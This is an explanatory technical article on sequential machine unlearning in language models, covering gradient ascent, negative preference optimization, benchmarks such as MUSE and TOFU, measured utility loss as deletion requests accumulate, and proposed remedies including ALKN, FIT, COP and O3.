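# Sequential machine unlearning: how language models lose utility as deletion requests accumulate

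## What is machine unlearning, and why do requests arrive one after another?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers first worked on it for small classifiers and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) over very large collections of text. Those collections contain private details, copyrighted books and material that could help someone do harm, so people have different reasons for wanting a model to unlearn something.

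Suppose a novelist asks a company to remove her book from a model trained on it. Deleting the file doesn't change the model, because training has already spread the book's influence across billions of numerical weights. The book is the *forget set*, meaning the data, or the knowledge in it, that the request covers. The *retain set* is the data whose knowledge the model should keep. Formally, this is all the rest of the training data, but in practice it is usually a modest sample. The *retrained model* is the one the company would have had if it had trained from the start without the book, and it is the standard for judging every method that needs less computation.

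Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state that standard formally. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and the definition has to compare probability distributions over models. *Exact unlearning* means that the procedure's outputs have the same distribution as models trained without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a handful of matching answers is not enough. The approximate version requires the distance between the two distributions, under a chosen measure, to stay at or below a chosen tolerance τ. Most of what people call *approximate unlearning* in language models is looser still. It changes an existing model with little compute, aiming for the retrained model's behaviour without any guarantee of matching it.

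The same standard applies to *utility*, meaning how well the model still does on everything it wasn't asked to forget. If the novel taught the model some general skill, the retrained model lacks that skill, so unlearning should remove it too. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning traces without permission. They argue that a model that has truly unlearned the traces should also lose whatever mathematical ability came from them. With an ordinary forget set, the effect can be tiny. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, found that retraining without the chosen news articles lowered the retain-set score only from 55.2 to 55.0, so almost any larger loss on that test is damage that forgetting the articles didn't require.

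### Why requests form a sequence

Retraining trivially meets the exact definition, but almost nobody can afford to do it on demand. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a median estimate of 490 million US dollars for training Grok 4. Changing the weights directly takes far less computation than retraining, even for small models. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) calculated that their method needed about 3.5 million times less.

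The requests also keep arriving, at different times. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025, in *SoK*, a survey of the field). In an example from Lee and colleagues, Alice asks a company to remove her data, and Bob asks 31 days later. The company must fulfil each request within 30 days, so it has to unlearn Alice's data before Bob asks, then process his request on the resulting model.

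An organisation has one month to respond to a request, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?*, and may take two more where the complexity and number of requests make that necessary. A company might therefore save up some requests and handle them together, but it could not do so indefinitely, and each new batch would still be applied to a model that the previous batch had changed.

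Write $M_0$ for the original model, $F_k$ for the forget set of request number $k$, and $U$ for the unlearning method. *Sequential unlearning*, also called continual unlearning, is then

$$M_k = U(M_{k-1}, F_k),$$

whereas removing everything in one batch is

$$M_{\text{batch}} = U(M_0,\; F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_k).$$

If $U$ were exact, both routes would give the same result as training without any of the forget sets. An approximate method does not guarantee this, and each round starts from the model that earlier rounds produced, including any damage they caused.

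Unlearning in sequence is not necessarily worse than unlearning in one batch, and in an early experiment it did less damage. Jang and colleagues made language models of up to 2.7 billion weights forget 128 passages, each 200 tokens long. Forgetting them all at once substantially lowered the average score on nine general benchmarks. Forgetting them in four successive chunks of 32 barely lowered it, and the models forgot the later chunks faster than the first. But those passages total about 26,000 tokens, much less than a novelist's request would cover (MUSE's Harry Potter set has 1.1 million). The researchers also stopped unlearning each chunk once the model reproduced it no better, on average, than text it had never seen.

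### Gradient ascent, and why it does not know when to stop

The simplest unlearning method runs training backwards. In ordinary training the model reads some text from a book and assigns a probability to what comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true continuation, so a surprised model has a high loss. The training program then works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest, and steps so as to lower the loss. *Gradient ascent* (GA) takes the same passage and the same gradient and steps the other way. Equivalently, it minimises

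$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the true continuation, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the forget set $F$.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The push on the model also doesn't fade as it forgets. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a toy classifier, where the size of the push on the correct answer is proportional to $1-p$, with $p$ the probability of that answer. Ordinary training raises $p$ towards one, so the push dies away, but gradient ascent lowers $p$ towards zero, so the push is strongest on passages the model has already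 forgotten. For a simple logistic model, and under some conditions on the data, the paper proves that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

At some point during unlearning, the model may come close to the retrained model, but nothing in the loss indicates when. Continuing past that point leads to *over-unlearning*, where the model assigns the book a lower probability than a model that had never been trained on it would. This can reveal that the book was in the training data.

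Zhang and colleagues observed the overshoot on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a test in which a model learns about 200 invented authors from 20 questions and answers each and must then forget some of them. When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case with no pattern they could find. In real use, the engineer also has no retrained model to compare with.

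Overshooting on one novel can hurt the model's grasp of other things because most of a novel is ordinary English, and the model uses the same weights for all its text. Lowering the probability of every token in the book therefore suppresses grammar and common knowledge as well as the plot. Two experiments fit this account. When Jang and colleagues gave a model of 1.3 billion weights ten unlearning passes over eight excerpts, the average benchmark score fell by 0.4 points if the excerpts were emails, 1.9 if they came from books and 4.5 if they were patent backgrounds. Forgetting structured text, such as code and lists of addresses, tended to do less harm than forgetting plain prose. Maini and colleagues found that knowledge more similar to the forgotten material suffered more. As a model forgot ten of the invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got worse quickly, its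 answers about real authors got worse more slowly, and its general world knowledge hardly changed. They call this knowledge entanglement. In other runs the model ended up producing gibberish on everything.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to slow the collapse. It adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half. The loss is

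$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big], \qquad r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before unlearning, so the ratio $r$ starts at one and shrinks as the passage becomes less likely. Its logarithm starts at zero and turns negative, and multiplying by $-\beta$, where β is a positive constant, makes it positive. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. Here that value rises from one half towards one, so its logarithm approaches zero. The loss therefore falls towards zero and can go no lower, whereas gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound.

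The practical effect is that NPO applies gradient ascent's push multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $W$ equals one, and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. If β is 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, and unlearning has made each token of a 100-token passage half as likely as before, $W$ is about 0.002 and the passage hardly changes the model's weights. With a smaller β, $W$ declines later, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

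In the logistic model, NPO drifts from its starting point in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, much more slowly than gradient ascent. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that some divergence is unavoidable in any attempt to reverse training. In MUSE, a single request under either plain NPO or plain gradient ascent reduced the retain-set score to zero.

### Repairs that use the retain set

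Neither loss includes a term for preserving the model's other knowledge and abilities, so researchers usually add one: total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss, where λ sets the balance. One common retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so the model continues to train on other books while it unlearns the novel. Another is a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. It is calculated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which compares the original and current models' next-token predictions on retain-set text. This penalty trains the model to match the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, rather than the text itself.

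When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on ordinary retain-set training from 0 to 2, utility improved and the model's behavior on the forgotten authors came closer to that of the retrained model. They conjecture that the extra training preserves sentence patterns while negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the particular facts. Raising the weight to 5 made the forgetting worse.

The protection covers only the text that the engineers sample. To limit computation, Maini and colleagues drew one retain example for each forget example, and their models still began to produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set. They also warn that a suitable retain set will be hard to find outside a constructed test. In MUSE, every repaired version of gradient ascent and NPO still lost utility on the first request.

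Another method, *task vectors*, trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits and records how each weight changed. It then subtracts those changes from the original model's weights, which should move the model away from the forget set.

### Is it unlearning at all?

So far in this section, the target has been a specific piece of training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the term "unlearning" to removing hazardous knowledge. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions serve as a proxy for such knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and a method does well if the model's accuracy on them drops. Researchers commonly compare that drop with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, to see whether the model has kept its general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) makes this comparison.

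Yoon and colleagues object to calling this unlearning because there is no defined forget set, nobody compares the result with a retrained model, and the test measures what they call the suppression of a capability. They also object to using the term for much of the other work described as unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the likelihood of certain outputs, but this does not generally make a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Paraphrased questions or a little further training often bring the supposedly forgotten answers back. They would keep the term for deletion judged against a retrained model, and call the other aims suppression, editing or alignment.

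Ren and colleagues instead classify gradient ascent and NPO as removal methods, because they sort methods by aim, but they too report growing evidence that many removal methods work like suppression in practice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, likewise classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, where the knowledge may persist in the weights.

One fair objection is that suppression may be enough for a company that only needs its chatbot to stop reciting the novel, and Yoon and colleagues agree that it often is. Another is that a definition based on retraining may look useless when nobody can pay to retrain a frontier model. They answer that a goal can be clear without being attainable, and that researchers can name a stand-in, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella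 term, provided each paper states which guarantee it claims.

The retrained model is also a problematic standard, because some unlearning methods cannot reliably match it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to one of the datasets, the forget set. The models diverged within a few steps, and the loss of accuracy on a school mathematics test differed by more than 20% between orders. Models trained on the forget set last were generally the slowest to forget it. If the same procedure produces different results in models with the same training data, it cannot make all of them match the retrained model. This argument covers methods that use only the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent and plain NPO, and leaves open how much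 a retain set might help. For the novelist, it means that the outcome of such a method depends partly on when her book appeared in training, which the engineers handling her request may not know.

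## How much utility is lost as requests accumulate?

Lee and colleagues designed MUSE around the interests of a novelist who wants her book removed from a model and the company that has to keep the model working. Three of the six criteria serve the novelist. The model should not reproduce her text word for word, be able to answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three serve the company. The model should keep its utility, cope with large forget sets, and keep performing as requests arrive one after another. Lee and colleagues call this last criterion *sustainability*.

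MUSE scores utility with a question-answering test. GPT-4 wrote questions about the retain set whose answers appear in it word for word, and the score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. The same test on forget-set questions measures how much knowledge of the deleted text remains. In the news test, both sets consist of BBC articles, so utility means remembering articles similar to the deleted ones. MUSE does not test general knowledge or reasoning.

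All the models have about 7 billion weights. For news, the researchers started from Llama 2, which Meta released before the BBC published the articles, and trained it on the retain set and 0.8 million tokens of forget set. Their retrained model is a second copy of Llama 2 trained only on the retain set, so retraining repeats only this last stage. For books, the retain set comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki.

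They compared eight methods. Six are versions of gradient ascent and NPO, each run plain, with retain-set training, and with the drift penalty. The other two are task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, which shifts the model's output probabilities away from those of a copy that has overfitted the forget set. They stopped gradient ascent and NPO after the first pass through the forget set that left utility below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if none did. The plain versions stopped after one pass.

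| News test, one request | Retain-set questions | Forget-set questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| Retrained model | 55.0 | 33.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain-set training | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 40.5 | 54.6 |
| NPO + drift penalty | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| Task vectors | 55.8 | 66.2 |
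| Who's Harry Potter | 28.3 | 21.2 |

No method came close to the retrained model on both columns. Task vectors kept all the utility because they removed almost nothing. The drift penalty limited the loss to between 17% and 19%, but those models still answered many questions about the deleted articles. Gradient ascent and NPO are indistinguishable here once they have the penalty, since the 95% confidence intervals around 44.8 and 45.4 each span about 11 points. On Harry Potter the same two versions lost more, falling from 66.9 to 37.2 and 44.6. (The paper's text puts the smallest loss of utility at 24.2%, which doesn't match its own table.)

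### Four requests on the news corpus

For the sequential test, Lee and colleagues collected more news articles, enlarging the forget set to 3.3 million tokens. They split it into four parts of about 0.8 million tokens and unlearned the parts in turn, using gradient ascent, NPO and the four repaired versions. They report that utility tends to fall significantly as requests accumulate, but they plot the decline without listing the values. They repeated this conclusion when they presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

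With plain gradient ascent and plain NPO, a single request of the same size had already reduced the model's utility to zero, so the evidence for a gradual decline comes from the four repaired versions.

Later papers repeated the test and give a better idea of the size of the loss. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduced SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, and found that it kept more utility than NPO after each request. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists SimNPO's retain-set scores on MUSE's scale as 47.5 after the first request, then 40.6, 41.4 and 29.8 after the next three. The score fell 37% between the first request and the fourth, and most of that drop came after the fourth. This doesn't include any utility lost to the first request.

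*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reran the test with much better results. It used NPO with a drift penalty but calculated the penalty on a larger set of pretraining text, and utility held up well through all four requests. The paper also notes that Lee and colleagues did not explain when they stopped unlearning each successive part, so it gave each part as many update steps as a single request had received. Much of the decline in MUSE may therefore be due to the retain data and the stopping rule.

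The original test was also small, with four requests, one corpus and one model size. It measured only utility, although the definition of sustainability allows for other measures. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the first batch of articles was still forgotten after the fourth request, so their result cannot show that deletion itself becomes unreliable.

### Five requests, step by step

In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tracked both outcomes. They split ten of TOFU's invented authors into five requests of two each. Because they were proposing a remedy, they had some incentive to leave the standard methods weak, but they tuned every method for its best balance of forgetting and utility.

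Their utility score runs from 0 to 1 and combines performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. It is a harmonic mean, so one very low component pulls the whole score down. "Refusal training" in the table means training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors.

| Model and method | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
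| 1B, gradient ascent | 0.599 | 0.524 | 0.467 | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.159 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.496 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.599 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.463 |
| 1B, refusal training | 0.599 | 0.562 | 0.248 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| 3B, gradient ascent | 0.667 | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.224 |
| 3B, NPO | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.548 | 0.456 |
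| 3B, SimNPO | 0.667 | 0.613 | 0.611 | 0.569 | 0.558 | 0.554 |
| 3B, refusal training | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.409 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

A test with only one request would have been misleading. After the first request, refusal training was the second-best method on the smaller model, but by the third it had destroyed almost all of that model's utility. On the larger model, NPO led SimNPO for three requests and then fell well behind it. Each figure comes from a single run, so small changes, such as SimNPO's slight rise at the end on the smaller model, may be noise. The collapses are far too large to be noise, and they appear in both models.

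How does this compare with a steady rate of loss? Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 3% loss per request. If each request removes 3% of whatever utility is left, 20 requests leave

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54,$$

or about 54% of the original. The 3% is a round number chosen for the example, and Ren and colleagues add that real losses per request are often much greater.

NPO on the 1B model comes fairly close to their illustration, with an average loss of just under 4% per request. Gradient ascent on the same model averaged about 23%, but its losses were uneven: the five requests removed 13%, 11%, 38%, 5% and 42% of the remaining utility. NPO's losses on the 3B model mostly grew with each request, from 1% to 3%, 8%, 7% and 17%. Extrapolating from the first request would have predicted a final score of 0.62 instead of the actual 0.456. SimNPO on the 1B model showed the reverse pattern,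 losing 10% on the first request and 14% over the next four combined. Because the losses follow such different patterns, no single rate will predict how many requests a model can take.

Utility changes even less regularly when the knowledge to be forgotten comes from the model's original training. Belieni and colleagues also made a 3B model forget 20 real, well-known people in five groups of four. Under gradient ascent, utility started at 0.497 and was 0.569, 0.484, 0.482, 0.004 and 0.366 after the five successive requests. The other three methods finished above the original score. The researchers expected some increase, because the methods train on the retain set and part of the utility test draws on the same questions. NPO's utility still fell from 0.706 after the first request to 0.603 after the fifth.

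After each request, they also measured forgetting over every request so far. On the 1B model, the overlap between NPO's answers and the forgotten ones fell from 0.44 after the first request to 0.32 after the fifth, so deleted material did not generally return. But an average could hide the return of material about one author, and the test used the same questions the model had unlearned. Gradient ascent and refusal training had even lower overlap, but a model that no longer answers anything properly will always score well on forgetting.

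### Hundreds of requests

A company with millions of users would face far more than five requests. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran up to 300 in a row to test their own remedy. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write 600 items covering personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content such as rumours. Some of the items served as the retain set, so the 300 requests averaged fewer than two items each.

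Gradient ascent damaged the models even when each request was small. On Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set collapsed within about 25 requests, although a single round of unlearning had little effect. After 300 requests, the model scored 24% on MMLU, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. The comparison model, trained only on the retain set, scored 66%. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights, lasted longer, reaching zero on the researchers' retain-set measure between 120 and 180 requests. Its larger size may not be the reason, since it also comes from a different model family.

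That measure compares the model with one trained on the retain set alone, and a score of 1 means they match. Under NPO, the 8B model scored 0.28 after 60 requests and 0.09 after 300. But its MMLU score was still 58%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 51% against 59% for the comparison model. MMLU and GSM8K therefore showed only moderate damage, much less than the first measure did. A company whose customers ask general questions might accept that result. It would be much worse for people whose data was meant to be kept but resembled the deleted data and was lost with it.

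Utility sometimes rose as requests accumulated. NPO with a drift penalty scored 0.68 after 60 requests and 0.60 after 300, with ups and downs in between. Gradient ascent with retain-set training started at almost zero and climbed to 0.48, perhaps because each request added more training on the retain set. Both patterns fit the rerun of MUSE in which a better retain set kept utility high.

Xu and colleagues also scored forgetting by closeness to the comparison model, so a method scores worse for forgetting too much as well as too little. NPO's score on the 8B model fell from 0.25 to 0.12 over the 300 requests, which is some evidence that the quality of deletion deteriorates too. The score doesn't distinguish between the two errors, but NPO was also erasing what the model knew from the retain set, so forgetting too much seems more likely than the return of deleted data.

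### Does splitting the data make the damage worse?

More requests usually mean more text to forget, so utility could decline over a sequence because of the amount of text alone. To separate that effect from the effect of repeated requests, researchers have to remove the same data both in a single request and over several.

In MUSE, Lee and colleagues unlearned news articles both in a single batch and in a four-part sequence. They tested four batch sizes, from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and utility was lowest at the largest size. The sequence covered the same 3.3 million tokens as the largest batch. The paper reports that utility declined in both cases but does not compare the final levels, so it remains unclear whether unlearning the articles in sequence did more harm than unlearning them all at once.

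In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that takes both images and text, on 100 invented people, then had it unlearn 50 of them, either all at once or in five rounds of ten. They tested gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a drift penalty, and NPO. Unlearning all 50 at once lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%. After five rounds, the model had lost almost all its ability, both on MMBench and on the people it was supposed to remember.

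This is the clearest evidence that splitting deletions into rounds can do harm, but five rounds may involve more weight updates than one, which could explain part of the gap. And although the single batch did little damage on the general test, in one run with gradient ascent it cut accuracy on photograph-based questions about the remaining people from 70.0% to 14.8%.

Jang and colleagues found that unlearning 128 passages in four chunks did less damage than unlearning them in one batch. Before unlearning, the model with 2.7 billion weights averaged 52.3% on the nine benchmarks. After it forgot 128 passages at once, its average ranged from 34.8% to 50.2% across five random selections of passages. Each of the four chunks contained 32 passages, a batch size that had been fairly safe.

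The stopping rule probably explains much of the disagreement. Because Jang and colleagues ended each round once the chunk was forgotten, later chunks received less unlearning, and the earlier ones still stayed forgotten. A method with a fixed number of passes makes as many on the fourth request as on the first, even if fewer would be enough. Jang and colleagues also removed far less text than MUSE's news articles contain.

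The benchmarks Jang and colleagues chose may have missed some of the damage. When the 2.7-billion-weight model unlearned 32 passages, its benchmark average fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%, but its perplexity on a broad collection of text rose from 10.4 to 17.9. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher is worse. Jang and colleagues doubt that it is the best measure of utility after unlearning, but such a large increase suggests that the model was damaged more than the benchmarks indicate.

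The same method did more damage over a longer sequence. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) applied it to 320 passages in ten batches, which keeps the batch size at 32. OPT 2.7B, a model of the same size from another family, lost more than 18% of its average accuracy on classification tasks and 13% of its score on dialogue. The change of model may account for some of the difference, but stopping early seems only to have postponed the damage.

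## Why does the damage build up, and can newer methods prevent it?

Part of the loss occurs because each request does some damage, and the damage adds up. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, call this *accumulative decline*. They argue that a second effect, *cascading degradation*, makes a request more harmful when others have come before it. Suppose the novelist's request follows one from another author who writes similar books. Unlearning the first author's books also lowers the probability the model gives to the text of the novelist's book, so the model has partly forgotten it before the engineers reach her request. They still apply the usual amount of unlearning, which is now too much.

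### Half-forgotten targets

Wuerkaixi and colleagues looked for this effect by removing 20 of TOFU's invented authors in five requests of four, using NPO with retain-set training. Before each request, they checked the probability the model gave to the correct answers about the next four authors, and it had already fallen well below its original value.

The researchers then unlearned each group separately, starting from the original weights every time, and tuned the learning rates so that the model forgot roughly the same amount either way. A request reduced utility more in the sequence than on its own, and the gap grew for later requests. Unlearning all the groups so far in one batch, again with forgetting matched, caused only a mild decline. Forgetting was matched in each comparison, so greater forgetting can't explain the extra damage. Similarity between requests also mattered. When the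 researchers alternated news articles with Harry Potter books, unlearning a book after news did less harm than unlearning it after another Harry Potter book.

They also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two labels. If two forget sets have similar inputs and the same labels, gradient ascent on the first makes the model's weights move further during the second than they would have without the first. The excess grows with the number of steps, because gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The proof covers only the movement of the weights, not the loss of utility. NPO's push fades as the probability of the text falls below its probability under the reference model. If the engineers make a new reference copy at each request, text the model has already partly forgotten gets the full push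 again.

The remedy, Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation (ALKN), builds on task vectors and subtracts 80% of the recorded weight changes at each request. To avoid overshooting, it weakens the training that produces those changes by multiplying each token's loss by $\sigma(10(p-1))$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token beforehand. This factor is 0.5 for a token the model was certain of and about 0.007 for one with a probability of one half, so text that the model has already partly forgotten has little effect on the weights. ALKN also trains only 30% of the weights, aiming to pick those that earlier requests did not change and that it can change without hurting performance on the retain set. Weights that earlier requests changed get a lower learning rate.

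On Phi-1.5, a small language model, ALKN's utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 over the five requests, while NPO with retain-set training finished at 0.184. Removing the loss factor lowered ALKN's final utility to 0.335, a bigger drop than from removing either of the other parts. That fits the cascading account, although this version also forgot more, which would itself do some extra damage.

### Overlapping requests

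Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on repeated wording. If Alice and Bob both ask a company to delete text that begins "My name is", only their names are private, but both requests also make "My name is" less likely. After hundreds of such requests, the model could lose ordinary words that it needs everywhere. Their method, FIT, has three parts:

- **Filtering.** FIT cuts each request into chunks and compares them with earlier requests. If a chunk closely resembles something the model has already unlearned, FIT checks whether leaving it out changes the model's loss on the request, and skips it if the change is small. This check is meant to keep Bob's name from being skipped because it resembles Alice's.
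- **Choice of algorithm.** FIT measures how sensitive the loss is to the request's text. Low-sensitivity requests get an aggressive method that trains on random labels, medium ones get NPO, and high ones get NPO with a drift penalty.
- **Choice of layers.** FIT switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, then updates only the 25% of layers that matter most.

In the 300-request test on Llama-3-8B, FIT's retain-set score fell from 0.88 after 60 requests to 0.71 after 120. It was still 0.71 after all 300, compared with 0.60 for NPO with a drift penalty. FIT's MMLU score was 65.6%, close to the comparison model's 66.0%.

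Xu and colleagues also removed each part in turn, and the results don't suggest that overlap is the main cause. The final score was 0.63 without filtering, 0.48 without the choice of layers, and 0.07 with one fixed algorithm. The last figure probably depends on which algorithm they fixed, since NPO with a drift penalty reached 0.60 by itself.

### Keeping new updates away from old deletions

Belieni and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between updates. Every request changes the same weights, so a later update can bring back deleted material or push the model even further from it, which reduces utility. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), is designed to keep later updates from changing how the model processes text it has already unlearned.

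Each layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. For each layer, COP does the following:

1. After a request, it runs the forget set through the model and records the inputs that reach the layer.
2. It finds the main directions among those inputs, keeps at most 256 new ones, and stores them as perpendicular columns of length one in a matrix $V$.
3. At the next request, it calculates the gradient $G$ of the combined forget and retain loss as usual.
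4. It replaces $G$ with the projected gradient

$$\tilde{G} = G(I-P), \qquad P = VV^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and updates the weights with $\tilde{G}$.

Multiplying an input by $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the stored directions. If $x$ lies entirely along them, then $Px = x$, so $\tilde{G}x = G(x - Px) = 0$ and the update leaves the layer's output $Wx$ unchanged. For example, if a layer has two inputs and the earlier forget set used only the first, the projection sets the first column of the gradient to zero, so the update can change only the weights attached to the second input.

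Belieni and colleagues prove that if this holds at every layer, and no other weights change, the model's output on the protected text stays exactly the same however many requests follow. Their experiments meet these conditions only approximately. COP discards the minor directions, some weights escape the projection, and the optimizer adjusts each step afterwards. The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases of the text. It also protects earlier deletions and promises nothing about utility, so the case for COP as a way to preserve utility rests on the test with five TOFU requests:

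| Final utility | 1B | 1B with COP | 3B | 3B with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.599 | – | 0.667 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.224 | 0.566 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.456 | 0.571 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.554 | 0.600 |
| Refusal training | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.056 | 0.477 |

The gain for gradient ascent on the 1B model is unlikely to come from better tuning, because the two versions scored almost the same (0.524 and 0.526) after the first request, when COP had nothing to protect yet. The version with COP did forget less. Its final overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.34, against 0.17 without COP, but the lower figure is partly because the model without COP could no longer answer much. It is less certain that interference caused the damage, because any restriction on updates might limit the damage. Protecting the same number of random directions would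 be a useful control.

COP also leaves the model less room to change with each request. In the worst case, each request adds the maximum of 256 protected directions, so a layer with 2,048 inputs would have no unprotected directions left after 2,048 / 256 = 8 requests, and the ninth could not change it. A cap of 16 would raise the limit to at least 128 requests, but utility in the experiments improved as the cap rose. The experiments used only five requests, too few to show what happens when the unprotected directions run out.

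### Leaving the original weights alone

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents O3, a system that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights whose output is added to that of the original layers. With the adapter, the model learns to give random answers or say "I don't know" when asked about deleted material. All requests share one adapter, and a penalty steers training on each new request away from the directions used for the previous one.

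A separate detector estimates how closely a query resembles the deleted material and sets the adapter's strength accordingly. Unrelated queries go to the original model, so O3 needs no retain set. But any query the detector misses goes there too, and the original model still contains the deleted material. Refusal rules kept outside the weights have the same weakness.

### Why do the results disagree?

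Other teams have tested ALKN and O3, with very different results. The tests use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Run by | Starting or ideal score | ALKN at end | O3 at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Phi-1.5, 5 requests | Wuerkaixi and colleagues | 0.524 | 0.453 | – |
| TOFU, 1B, 5 requests | Belieni and colleagues | 0.599 | 0.004 | 0.576 |
| TOFU, 3B, 5 requests | Belieni and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.040 | 0.639 |
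| Real people, 3B, 5 requests | Belieni and colleagues | 0.497 | 0.156 | 0.062 |
| Mixed items, 8B, 300 requests | Xu and colleagues | 1 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

O3's results are easier to explain. On TOFU, it kept about 96% of the model's utility but forgot little. In the 1B model, 84% of the tokens in the answers it was meant to forget were still the model's top guess, compared with 97% before unlearning. In the test with real people, O3 forgot well but lost most of the utility. Both results could come from its detector, if it flagged too few questions on TOFU and too many in the test with real people. Belieni and colleagues reused O3's TOFU settings for the second test, where the questions the model was supposed to keep answering were also about famous people.

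The gap for ALKN is much larger. Wuerkaixi and colleagues say that it keeps over 95% of utility, although their own Phi-1.5 figures give 87%. On three Harry Potter books, it kept 66% of the retain-set score and 73% of a score on general text. Even these losses are far smaller than a fall to 0.004. The two teams used different models, but request size can't explain the collapse, because the requests Wuerkaixi and colleagues used covered twice as many authors.

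Tuning may explain some of it. Belieni and colleagues tried 12 settings for ALKN, including the learning rate its developers had used. For TOFU, they then chose the setting with the highest harmonic mean of final utility and "forget quality", a p-value from a statistical comparison with the retrained model. These p-values can be tiny. ALKN's developers reported 0.00013 after their fourth request, when utility was still 0.458. Because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values, this rule would select a model with almost no utility (0.004) and a high p-value over a model with good utility and a p-value of 0.001.

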